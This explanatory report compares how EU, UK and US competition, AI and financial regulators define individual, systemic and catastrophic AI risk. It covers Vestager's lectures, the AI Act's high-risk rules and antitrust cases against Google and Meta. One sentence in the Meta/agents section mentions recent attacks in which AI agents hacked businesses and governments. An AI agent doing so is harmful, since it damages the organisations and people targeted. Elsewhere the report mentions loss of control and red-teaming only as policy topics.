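# How regulators and competition authorities describe catastrophic and systemic risk from AI

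## Who the regulators are and what they mean by individual, systemic and catastrophic harm

Several kinds of public authority oversee artificial intelligence (AI), and in the 2020s many of them began to warn that it could cause large-scale harm. A competition official may fear that a handful of companies will end up controlling the technology, while a central banker worries that many banks will rely on the same model and make the same mistakes at the same time. An official who oversees AI developers may be thinking of a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon. "Systemic risk" is a common term for such fears, but it means different things in finance and in AI law. These differences arise partly because each official works for a body that a legislature or a group of governments set up to protect something in particular, with powers chosen for that purpose.

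### Three kinds of authority

Competition authorities protect rivalry between firms, on the theory that it keeps prices down and quality up for buyers. In the European Union (EU), this is mainly the job of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and in the United Kingdom it is the job of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) shares the job with the Justice Department, whose Antitrust Division can also prosecute cartels as crimes. All of these authorities can demand documents from companies and act against harmful mergers and abuses of market power. The Justice Department has to persuade a court, though, while the Commission can issue a decision and a fine itself. The CMA and the FTC also protect consumers, for instance from deceptive product claims.

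These powers work best against something a firm has done or proposes to do. Officials at these agencies can open a case when an AI company buys a rival, ties up the supply of chips through an exclusive contract or lies about what its chatbot can do. They have very little to act on when a published model might one day help a terrorist, however seriously they take that possibility.

Authorities that regulate technology itself are newer. The clearest example is the European AI Office. It enforces part of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, against developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms can build into their products. The European Commission describes the Office's purpose as guaranteeing health, safety and fundamental rights while giving businesses legal certainty. *Article 3*, the Commission's official online text of the Act's definitions,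 defines the Office as a function of the Commission and treats any reference to the Office in the Act as a reference to the Commission, so the Office is not an independent agency.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to use its full powers over these developers. According to a law firm's guide, WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures and impose fines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Access for evaluation matters most here because it lets officials study what a model could do before anyone has complained.

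Financial authorities divide their work in a more complicated way. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) protects investors and tries to keep securities markets fair and orderly. It writes rules for brokers, investment advisers and exchanges, and takes offenders to court. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank (ECB) set interest rates, supervise banks and watch over the stability of the whole financial system. Policy aimed at the whole system rather than individual firms is called macroprudential policy.

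The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), chaired by the President of the ECB, is responsible for this work in the EU. Under *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), the Board collects information, ranks the risks it finds, issues warnings and recommendations, and monitors how recipients respond. Its General Board, which includes the governors of the national central banks, can publish a warning by a two-thirds vote. The regulation's list of tasks does not include the power to fine banks or give them orders. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 governments set up in 2009, does comparable work among finance ministries, central banks and regulators worldwide, and cannot bind its members either.

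An agency's mandate probably affects what its officials notice. A board of central bankers whose main tool is a warning has good reason to look for trouble early, and will mostly look in banks and markets. An antitrust lawyer has reason to wait for evidence that would stand up in court. But mandates do not determine everything, since two heads of the same agency can read the same statute quite differently, and the European Commission has powers over both competition and AI.

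### Individual, collective and societal harm

Officials also differ over who is harmed. In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021) defines harm as a wrongful setback to somebody's interest and distinguishes three types of AI harm. Individual harm is a setback to an identifiable person's interest. Collective harm is the sum of such setbacks across the members of a group, who may be strangers to one another. Societal harm is a setback to an interest that everyone in a society shares and that goes beyond the sum of their separate interests.

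Her own example is a biased face-recognition system, but a hiring model shows the same distinction. Suppose a large employer ranks job applications with a model trained on the firm's past decisions, and the model scores women below equally qualified men. A woman who loses an interview this way suffers individual harm. All the women the model has marked down suffer collective harm, which is in principle the sum of their individual harms. The societal harm is different in kind, because the model also damages an interest that everyone shares, including men, retired people and women who would never apply to this firm, in living in a country where sex does not decide who gets work.

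The distinction matters in practice because much of the law is enforced only when an individual complains. Smuha gives three reasons why that person may never complain. The first is a knowledge gap, as when a rejected job applicant has no idea that a model scored her, let alone how. The second is a threshold problem, since one lost interview is rarely worth the cost of a lawsuit. The third, which Smuha calls the egocentrism problem, is that people consent to a practice for their own benefit and so give up a protection that would have served others, roughly as an applicant does when she ticks the box allowing automated screening.

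Societal harm also tends to appear late and build up. One employer with a biased ranking tool does limited damage to equality across a country. But if most employers in an industry buy the same tool, women may stop training for the work, and by then it is hard to say whether the developer, the vendor, the employers or the recruiters who trusted the ranking are responsible. Smuha calls this difficulty "the problem of many hands", a term borrowed from earlier writers.

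Smuha's remedy comes from environmental law. EU residents can ask a public authority for information about pollution, or comment on a project that needs an environmental impact assessment, without proving that they have been harmed themselves. She proposes similar arrangements for AI: public impact assessments, an agency that monitors effects on society, and a right to challenge public decisions without first showing a personal injury. She concedes that damage to the rule of law or to equality is harder to measure than an oil spill. She suggests breaking such interests down into more concrete elements, as existing indices of the rule of law do, but a regulator would probably still find it much easier to convince a court with a list of rejected applicants.

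Societal harm does not require a disaster. The hiring model could damage equality for twenty years without any dramatic event.

### Three official meanings of "systemic risk"

The oldest official meaning of systemic risk comes from finance. The ESRB's founding regulation defines it as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could have serious consequences for the real economy, meaning production, jobs and trade outside finance. *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), written by staff of the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the FSB after the financial crisis, gives nearly the same definition but adds that the disruption must be caused by an impairment of all or part of the financial system.

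With that addition, a collapse in share prices that makes households poorer and causes a recession is not a systemic event unless it also disrupts some financial service, for example by weakening banks until they cut their lending. The original shock may come from outside finance. Under the guidance, how systemic a firm is depends on its size, whether others could replace its services, and its links to the rest of the system. It also depends partly on timing, since in a weak economy the failure of quite a minor firm can set off a general loss of confidence. Central bankers have this meaning of "systemic" in mind when they worry about many banks using the same AI model.

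The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on online platforms, also uses the term "systemic risk" for the effects of very large platforms on society. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) explains that these are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or 10 percent of its population. Article 34 of the Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), requires their providers to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of their services.

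The DSA has no general definition of systemic risk, but lists risks that include illegal content and harm to public health, the protection of children and a range of fundamental rights. It also lists negative effects on civic discourse and elections, which the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) address. A platform's reach is enough to make these risks systemic, whereas in finance a risk has to spread from one institution to the next.

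The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale to the products that other firms build on the models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models have shown, so what counts as high-impact changes as the technology advances. Other articles of the Act set the working thresholds. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists the large-scale harms more concretely as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence, harmful manipulation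 and threats to fundamental rights.

The biased hiring model shows how much these meanings differ. If LinkedIn, which the Commission counts among the very large platforms, ran a tool that ranked women lower in job searches, it would have to consider this a systemic risk under the DSA, because non-discrimination is one of the rights that Article 34 names. A single employer running the same tool on its own computers would have no such duty. A financial supervisor would not call the bias systemic, and under the AI Act it would be a systemic risk only if it came specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models, which a simple ranking tool lacks. The Act deals with hiring tools separately, as "high-risk" systems, a category based on what a system is for.

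These meanings have fairly little in common. In each, the damage reaches people well beyond the firm that causes it and its customers, and the firm has too little reason of its own to prevent it. So a central banker and an AI Office official who both call for action on systemic risk from AI may mean largely different things.

### Catastrophic and existential risk

Two further terms describe how bad an outcome would be. A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death or very large damage, and some US state laws set the threshold as a number of casualties or a dollar amount of damage. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered disease that killed a million people would be a catastrophe by any definition, but humanity would survive it and could recover. An official can therefore take seriously evidence that AI could help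 cause such an epidemic and still doubt that AI could cause human extinction.

None of the legal definitions of systemic risk above mentions extinction. A banking crisis can be systemic, and catastrophic in its cost, without threatening anyone's survival. On the Commission's list for advanced models, loss of control is closest to what people who fear extinction have in mind, but a much smaller event could also fall under it. The AI Act also uses the term "serious incident" for harms that can be much smaller, including the death of one person or a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights.

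### Framing

Choosing among these terms also frames the danger. In *Framing*, the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) defined framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more prominent in a text, to promote a particular way of understanding it. A full frame defines a problem, identifies a cause, makes a moral judgement and recommends a remedy. Entman's example is American news coverage during the Cold War, which presented foreign civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral offence and US support for the other side as the solution.

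Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky to show that framing can change decisions. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the programmes were described this way, 72 percent chose the certain option. Only 22 percent chose it when the same programmes were described by the number who would die (400 for certain, or a two-thirds chance of 600). Each description drew attention to either the lives saved or the deaths, and away from the other. Entman argues that what a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes.

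Entman's account of framing may apply less well to regulators. He wrote about news and public opinion, and he thought frames were powerful partly because most people know little about most political questions. Officials usually know their subject, but they have another reason to frame selectively, since they start with the remedies the law has given them. A regulator whose main power is to block mergers has an incentive to describe a problem that blocking a merger would solve.

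Suppose one vendor sells the hiring model used by most of a country's large employers. An official charged with protecting individuals would probably define the problem as unfair rejections, trace them to biased data and careless employers, conclude that the applicants had suffered discrimination, and seek redress for them and a corrected model. A competition official might see employers with no other supplier, blame exclusive contracts or a string of acquisitions, conclude that the vendor had abused its market power, and try to open the market to rivals. That could lower prices and still leave the bias unchanged if the rivals trained their models on the same kind of data.

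## The view that protecting individuals comes first

Although Margrethe Vestager was a competition official, she put individuals first when she described the dangers of AI, and her usual example was a person applying for a mortgage. As an executive vice-president of the European Commission until 2024, she ran both its competition policy and its digital policy, and her antitrust cases included three against Google.

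Daily Friend's *EU official dismisses threat of AI* (2023) reports that she told the BBC in June 2023 that AI might pose a risk of human extinction, but that the likelihood was "quite small". She worried more about banks and local social services judging people by their gender, their colour or where they lived. By April 2024 she seemed to take the danger to humanity more seriously, and argued that governments would handle it better if they protected individuals first.

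### "A new world"

Vestager made this argument on 9 April 2024, in a lecture at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and an interview afterwards. J. Robert Oppenheimer ran the Institute for almost twenty years after leading the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. *Speech by Executive Vice President Vestager on technology and politics* (Vestager, 2024) takes its theme from a recent film about him, in which Niels Bohr tells him that the bomb is "a new world", not just a new weapon. The bomb had raised the stakes of war so far that states had to cooperate, and she thought digital technology was changing the world as deeply. She said that large platforms were "challenging democracy" and that general-purpose AI was "challenging humanity".

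Her complaint about platforms was that public debate had moved into private chats and personal feeds, where algorithms promote whatever stirs people's emotions. People who no longer share the same facts, she argued, stop trusting anyone outside their own group. She thought the EU had probably come to the problem too late with laws such as the Digital Services Act, but had a chance to act early on AI.

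What she meant by a challenge to "humanity" is less clear. She partly meant danger to humankind from a technology with enormous power and no set purpose, but she also seems to have meant something people can lose while they are all still alive. She talked about predictive policing and the surveillance of minorities, and Axios' *AI is repeating A-bomb's story, says EU tech overseer* reports that she worried in the interview that people would give up human relationships for chatbot companions.

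Vestager treated the "alignment problem" in a similar way. AI researchers generally use this term for the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. She asked how to make the technology reflect the societies people want instead of amplifying existing injustices. On her reading, a lender's model that has learned old prejudices from past decisions is already a small example of the alignment problem.

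### Why individuals come first

In the lecture, Vestager said the debate about existential risks to humanity was worth having but should not distract from the risks people face today, because these are also existential for the person concerned. Her examples were whether someone gets a mortgage, a university place or the right medical treatment. She told Axios these were "individual existential risks" and added job applications and other loans. She said governments would have a much better chance of dealing with threats to humanity if they dealt with these risks first. Researchers have since studied whether the debate distracts from present risks.

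She never set out the whole argument in one place, but most of it is in the lecture, the interview and an essay she had published a month earlier, *How to Think About AI Policy* (2024). The argument starts from the claim that a single decision can determine the course of a life. In the essay she pointed out that a mortgage gives someone a home and a way to build wealth, and that a patient's survival can depend on software that looks for disease in a brain scan.

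The term "existential" covers a lasting loss of humanity's prospects as well as extinction. A refused loan can do something similar to one person's prospects, though applying the word to it may sound like an exaggeration. Somebody whom every bank turns down at thirty may still be renting at seventy, with no house to leave to her children. A widely used model can do this to everyone like her in the country, not just to the people who come to one prejudiced loan officer's desk.

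Vestager said in the lecture that rights are only as valuable as the capacity to enforce them. A woman's right to equal treatment from her bank is of little use if she runs into the knowledge gap that Smuha described, or has nobody to complain to. Even without these obstacles, someone has to decide what a fair and accurate credit model is and how to test for one, so Vestager wanted governments to move quickly on standards, methods and benchmarks.

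The last part of the argument is that the institutions needed to protect individuals also help protect humanity. Vestager told Axios that trust in AI companies grows when something keeps them on track, and she named the European AI Office and the American and British safety institutes. She also wanted a "red-teaming sector" to develop, with specialists who attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. To find out whether an advanced model could help somebody make a biological weapon, governments would need agreed tests, skilled testers and an authority that a company cannot ignore, which is much the same as what they need to protect individuals. A government that has never made a bank explain its credit model probably has neither the staff nor the experience to challenge a leading AI developer.

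Another reason to begin with individuals, though Vestager did not give it, is that officials can improve their methods by working on ordinary harms. Banks make millions of credit decisions, so a regulator who writes a poor test for credit models will hear about it from complaints and can write a better one. Regulators could not correct their methods after human extinction, so the methods have to be reasonably good before anyone relies on them for the worst cases.

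Vestager also argued in her essay that AI will not reach its potential unless people trust it, so she saw regulation as helping innovation. Trust arguably matters even more for preventing a catastrophe. Governments might have to delay a useful product because of a danger that most voters cannot see, and voters would be more likely to accept the delay from an authority that had already dealt with unfair decisions about their loans and jobs.

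The essay also gives an example of one rule protecting both a person and a society. Fake pornographic images of the singer Taylor Swift reached 47 million views on X before the platform suspended the user who shared them. Vestager pointed out that such images can damage a person's mental health, and that the same technique could threaten a whole population if used in an election. Her remedy for both was to require companies to mark AI-generated content so that people and machines could recognise it.

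### The comparison with 1955

Vestager compared digital policy in 2024 with nuclear policy in 1955. Scientists had developed nuclear energy, she said, but politicians decided whether to use it as a weapon or as a source of power. The lecture dates the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes the safe and peaceful use of nuclear technology, to "around 1955". The Axios report gives the correct year, 1957. She credited the agency with creating the conditions for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which countries began signing in 1968.

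In her account, the institution came first and made the larger agreement possible. Her plan for AI follows the same order. Countries would first regulate AI at home, as the EU had done with the AI Act, and protecting loan applicants belongs to this stage. Democracies would then agree on common rules, which the G7 countries had begun to do with a voluntary code of conduct. Eventually every state would have to join, including rivals, because she thought safe AI would take "everyone or no one".

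### High-risk uses under the AI Act

Vestager described the AI Act as a law about the uses of AI, with heavier duties for riskier uses. Unlocking a phone with one's face needs no special rules, while the Act bans practices such as social scoring. The high-risk category lies between the two and covers most of the decisions that she called existential.

An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first is through a use listed in Annex III to the Act. INNOQ's *High-Risk AI Systems (Article 6(2))* gives the annex's eight areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The second, according to the text reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, applies to AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside body's assessment before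 sale. Software that reads brain scans would normally qualify this way, as a medical device.

The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples of which software used in essential services counts as high-risk. A model that scores people for a consumer loan or a mortgage is high-risk even if a credit agency runs it and a bank makes the decision. So is a tool that flags benefit claims as possible fraud for a human to check, because the flag alone can delay or stop a payment. Software that only values the house offered as security is not high-risk. Neither are models for lending to people who trade shares with borrowed money, since the Commission does not consider such lending an essential service. A tool that translates a benefits application is exempt under an exception for narrow, preparatory tasks. In most of these cases, the classification depends on whether the software influences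 what a particular person gets.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the Act's term for the company that develops the system. Before selling the system, the provider must assess its risks and make sure it is robust, secure and open to human oversight. It must also look for and correct biases that could lead to discrimination. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* also lists more formal duties. The provider must put the system through a conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements), declare that it complies, register it, keep its logs and correct faults that appear later.

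The bank or public office that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, also has duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, keep logs for at least six months and make sure that any data it controls is representative. If the deployer has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must suspend the system and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also tell people when it uses high-risk AI to make, or help make, decisions about them.

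The European Commission's *Article 27* also requires public bodies, and any firm that uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. They have to identify which groups the system is likely to affect, what harm it could do them and how people can complain, and then report the results to the authorities. A bank, for example, has to consider how its credit scoring system could affect women or immigrants as groups before it rejects any applicants.

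EU lawmakers have postponed these duties for the Annex III uses until 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. After that, a company that breaks them can be fined up to the same maximum as a developer of general-purpose models.

### What a refused loan applicant can demand

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a mortgage after a credit agency's model gives her a low score. Under the rules above, the bank should already have told her that it uses high-risk AI, which partly addresses the knowledge gap.

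The European Commission's *Article 86* lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where no other EU law already gives her this right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, points out that the EU's data protection law contains an equivalent right. She may therefore end up relying on that law instead.

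The bank might reply that it followed the score, which was low because of a ten-month gap in her employment. She knows that she was on maternity leave during those months. Article 86 does not entitle her to the loan or even to a new decision, but she can use the explanation to ask the bank to reconsider, or to sue for discrimination under other laws. She can also complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, as Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* explains. If the authority finds that the model treats all maternity leave as unemployment, the provider has to correct it, which also helps women who never complained or never knew why they were refused.

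### The same reasoning in 2025 and 2026

The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), a guide on the website of the Austrian social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), makes a similar case. It describes the right to explanation as a central pillar of responsible AI, because people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. Like Vestager, it links high legal standards to consumers' trust in AI. Outside government, *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people cannot challenge a decision if they do not know the reasons for it.

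EU lawmakers reasoned the same way when they amended the AI Act in July 2026. In the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they wrote that biased scoring tools can keep whole groups of people from public services. Finding such bias requires data, such as applicants' ethnicity, whose use EU law normally restricts. Providers of high-risk systems already had an exception for this purpose. The lawmakers extended it to organisations that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI, provided that the data is strictly necessary and strict safeguards are in place.

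From 2 December 2026, the same law bans AI systems for making realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The lawmakers called such images sexual violence against individuals, particularly women, and said that AI enables this abuse "at scale". The ban also covers general image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The possible safeguards they list include training a model to refuse requests, filtering its output and detecting abuse by users. AI developers use the same methods to stop people from getting help with biological weapons, so in this case at least, a rule that protects individuals also gives companies and regulators practice with defences against catastrophe.

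## The view that the danger lies in a few firms' control of AI

Seven weeks before her Princeton lecture, Vestager described the danger of AI differently. At a Brussels event on how to avoid a "Big Tech" monopoly on AI, she spoke about who would control the technology. Competition authorities in the EU, the UK and the US were by then giving much the same account. In their account, a few firms control the resources needed to build AI, and they strengthen that control through deals with other firms until customers, rivals and governments depend on them. When one of these firms then makes a mistake or abuses its position, the damage reaches nearly everyone.

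### How control builds up

In her speech *Making Artificial Intelligence Available to All* (European Commission, 2024), Vestager compared AI with the internet services of the mid-2000s. Twitter and Facebook could grow quickly because no large company was in their markets yet, and the need for competition authorities to act became clear only around 2014. She doubted that authorities would have as long to act on AI. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, need huge amounts of data, cloud computing and chips. The companies that have these can also afford the best engineers, so she did not expect "a handful of college drop-outs" to outperform OpenAI or Google's DeepMind.

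Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to January 2025, had made a similar argument in a newspaper essay in May 2023. According to *Lina Khan says that decades-old lessons from IBM could guide the way* (Bove, 2023), she wrote that "a handful of powerful businesses" controlled the raw materials of AI, meaning cloud services, computing power and data. She thought officials could prevent a repeat of the 2000s by acting early, and cited older cases as evidence. The US government sued IBM in 1969, and under that pressure IBM began to sell its software separately from its computers, which helped create an independent software industry. AT&T settled another case in 1982 by agreeing to give up its 23 local telephone companies. Bove cites a study that found telecommunications patents then rose 19 percent by 1990, after stagnating or falling for a decade.

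A firm that controls one input can use it to gain an advantage in the markets that depend on it. According to *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026), Gail Slater, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, worries that a dominant cloud provider could favour its own AI products through lower prices or better access to computing power. Acquisitions can have the same effect. In September 2026 the chip company Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open AI models, for $12.93 billion. The Justice Department is asking whether the deal could tie those developers to Nvidia's chips, which run on Nvidia's own software. The FTC is reportedly investigating Arm, which licenses essential processor designs to other companies while also competing in the market for data-centre chips.

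The evidence on partnerships is weaker. Malloch, Green and Rudra, lawyers at the firm Linklaters, note that the EU and UK authorities examined several partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers under merger rules, and cleared every one without conditions. The partnerships may have been harmless, or rules designed for takeovers may be a poor way to judge an investment that leaves the smaller company formally independent.

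Customers become dependent on a supplier when it is hard to leave. Von Thun (2026), who directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, argues in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* that this will happen with AI agents, which can shop, send emails and make reservations. People can switch fairly easily from one chatbot to another, he writes, but an agent that knows a user's preferences and works through their bank, calendar and email is much harder to replace. Rival developers can be dependent too, if they rent computing power from a company whose models compete with theirs. As for governments, Bologa quotes ten civil society organisations that want the EU to investigate the Hugging Face deal, partly because they fear for "Europe's strategic autonomy".

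Concentration raises questions of safety as well as price. The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *The Jensen Huang affair is a warning against market concentration* (2026) argues that concentration among digital platforms has already turned technical failures into global outages, and cites a 2025 failure at Amazon's cloud business that cut millions of people off from critical applications. Khan often made a similar point about ordinary goods while she chaired the FTC, saying that if a few companies make most of the infant formula, trouble at one of them can empty the shelves. Financial supervisors have a similar worry about banks that share a few suppliers.

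Abuse can spread in the same way. Von Thun warns that the companies behind popular agents could charge sellers unreasonable commissions, manipulate consumers and carry out surveillance. He compares corporate control of agents with the recent attacks in which AI agents hacked businesses and governments, and calls it an "equally dangerous" threat. That is a campaigner's judgement, and he supports it mostly with reasons to expect a monopoly. It is harder to say how bad the monopoly would be compared with the hacks.

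### "Entrenched or irreversible harms"

The authorities set out their shared position on 23 July 2024, in a document signed by Vestager, Khan, Sarah Cardell of the CMA and Jonathan Kanter, then head of the Antitrust Division. Vestager, Cardell and colleagues (2024), in *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products*, describe three risks to competition:

- **Control of key inputs.** A small number of companies could exploit bottlenecks in chips, computing power, data and expertise, and gain "outsized influence" over how AI develops.
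- **Existing market power.** Large digital firms could use the power they already have, for instance over the channels through which people get AI products, to protect themselves from new competitors or to take over new markets.
- **Partnerships and investments.** Major firms could use these to weaken or absorb companies that might otherwise have challenged them, although the statement accepts that some such deals do no harm.

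The authorities set out three principles. First, firms with market power should deal fairly, which mainly means not shutting others out. Second, AI products should be interoperable, or able to work with one another, and the authorities say they will closely examine any claim that this would weaken users' privacy or security. Third, businesses and consumers should have a real choice of products, so the authorities will look at lock-in and at investments that give a large firm control of a newcomer without a formal merger.

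The statement commits the four authorities to act on these risks "before they become entrenched or irreversible harms". The authorities use "irreversible" to describe the state of a market. A company with many users collects more data, which improves its product and attracts more users, until competitors cannot catch up. This can happen without any deaths, and even if most people like the product.

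Khan's examples suggest that "irreversible" is too strong even for markets. AT&T was a monopoly for most of the twentieth century before a legal settlement broke it up. The permanent losses were the companies that never started during that time and what they would have invented. Those losses may be very large, but a country can recover from a bad monopoly, even if slowly.

Besides their concerns about prices, the authorities warn in the joint statement that the free flow of information could suffer if content creators have too few buyers for their work. Vestager had gone further in February. She said that a language model depends on somebody's choice of inputs, and asked whether Europeans wanted their opinions to rely on systems controlled by "tech oligarchs and their shareholders". In Smuha's terms this is a societal harm, because even people who never use a chatbot have an interest in how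 their fellow citizens form opinions.

Much of the joint statement follows earlier work by the CMA, which opened a review of foundation models, also called general-purpose models, in May 2023. It published a first report that September and an update in April 2024. The update describes more than 90 interconnected partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, and its main concerns are almost the same as the statement's three risks.

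According to Bove, the CMA's review asked whether AI markets would remain competitive and whether the technology threatened consumer protection. The CMA deliberately left safety and security, along with copyright and privacy, to the government and other regulators. This was probably sensible for an agency with no power to test a model for dangerous capabilities. As a result, the reports cover who might end up controlling the most advanced models in far more detail than what those models might do.

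### Google and the publishers

In December 2025 the Commission opened an investigation into Google's use of other people's content for AI. Jeffrey, in *EU probes Google for "illegally" scraping the web*, explains that the investigation covers AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, and AI Mode, which answers searches like a chatbot. Both may draw on articles that publishers made available so people could find them through search. The Commission is also examining whether Google trained its models on YouTube videos while restricting other AI developers' access to them.

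The Commission suspects that Google harmed two groups. Publishers and video creators, who are more Google's suppliers than its competitors, may have had to accept unfair terms without payment or a realistic way to refuse. A publisher that refuses may lose its place in the search results. Rival AI developers may have suffered because Google had privileged access to content they could not get. Malloch and colleagues call the treatment of publishers an "exploitative" abuse, a type that authorities rarely pursued until recent years, whereas the harm to rivals is a more familiar kind of case. Google replied that the Commission's action risked stifling innovation in a market "more competitive than ever".

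The publishers allege a third kind of harm, to society. The European Publishers Council complained to the Commission in February 2026. Greatreporter's *European Publishers Council files formal antitrust complaint against Google over AI Overviews* (2026) quotes the Council's chairman as saying the damage would be "structural and irreversible". He argued that media pluralism and democratic debate depended on quick enforcement, and the Council expects small and regional publishers to disappear first. Teresa Ribera, Vestager's successor as competition commissioner, used similar language when she said that progress in AI must not come at the expense of "the principles at the heart of our societies". But the Commission's stated concerns are unfair terms and disadvantaged rivals. Damage to democracy may help explain why the case matters to her, but it is much harder to prove under competition law.

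By the autumn of 2026 the dispute had narrowed to whether publishers can now refuse to let Google use their content in AI search. Reuters' *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026) reports that Google announced an opt-out in June, as UK regulators ordered it to let publishers restrict the use of their content. According to Stanciuc's *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* (2026), the Commission then sent publishers a questionnaire, and their answers may decide whether the opt-out is enough. Stanciuc's *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (2026) reports that a press association has also asked the French competition authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews.

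### Meta and rival chatbots

The case against Meta is about access to customers. On 15 October 2025 Meta introduced a policy banning other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from the interface businesses use to connect to WhatsApp. The ban took effect in January 2026 and left Meta AI as the only assistant on the service. In March Meta let rivals back in for a fee, but the European Commission considered the fee so high that it amounted to the same ban. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days and maintain it during the investigation (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026).

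The Commission issued this temporary order before reaching a final view on whether Meta broke the law. To issue such an order, it must find an infringement "at first sight" and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. It had used this power only once before under the current rules, against the chip company Broadcom. Ribera argued that competition in a fast-moving market can disappear long before a final decision, and that the harm would be "almost impossible to repair". People who want early action against catastrophic risks reason in much the same way, but EU competition law already lets officials act on that reasoning when the danger is to a market.

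The harm in this case is mainly to competitors and to the structure of the AI assistant market. Ribera also mentioned consumers, who would keep their choice of assistant on WhatsApp. The Commission did not allege a broader harm to society or claim that Meta AI was unsafe.

Meta has argued from the start that rivals do not need WhatsApp because people can get chatbots from app stores, websites and devices. AFP's *EU warns Meta it must open up WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots* reports both this argument and the Commission's worry that access to more than three billion WhatsApp users could give Meta an advantage over smaller entrants. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that, after the order, Meta called the decision "regulatory overreach" and complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get a paid product for free. Meta has a point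 about who benefits, since half of the complainants are American AI companies, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition, orders WhatsApp access restored*. But smaller services such as Luzia and Poke also lost access.

The law firm Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* says the Commission still has to prove that rival assistants cannot do without access to WhatsApp and that losing it eliminates effective competition. It adds that a court suspended an earlier order of this kind, against the data company IMS Health in 2001, partly because the harm was not irreparable. The Commission rejected Meta's argument that rivals did not need WhatsApp, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Meta said in June that it would appeal.

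### Where the authorities stood in late 2026

Ribera now connects competition with safety more directly than the joint statement did. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that in September 2026 she argued that competition in AI reduces risk and spoke about the need to regulate AI companies. Some AI developers want permission to coordinate on safety, including on the pace of development. The dispute over granting it centers on whether competition makes AI safer.

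US officials are less worried about the companies that build models. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson described competition among them as "pretty ferocious" in August 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), he sees the biggest risks in the chips, electricity and construction that the models require. His view supports Vestager's point about scarce inputs but casts some doubt on her expectation that established companies would face little disruption. In the Society for Computers & Law's *Exploring Artificial Intelligence and Competition Podcast*, a panel that included an official from the French authority thought that open models and rapid progress put real pressure on established developers, but that new companies find it much harder to grow than to start.

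European authorities are mostly applying existing laws, some of them quite new. The CMA dealt with AI Overviews through the UK's digital markets law, which lets it write specific rules for a company it has found to have "strategic market status". The Commission has used the Digital Markets Act, which sets standing obligations for the largest platforms. In July 2026 it ordered Google to give rival AI assistants the same access to Android features as its own assistant, Gemini, and to share anonymised search data with competing search engines and chatbots. For Google's use of publishers' content, though, Ribera preferred the older law on abuse of dominance because it could cover more of the company's conduct. Malloch and colleagues, who describe these choices, also report that the French authority recommended using existing law first in its July 2026 opinion on AI agents.

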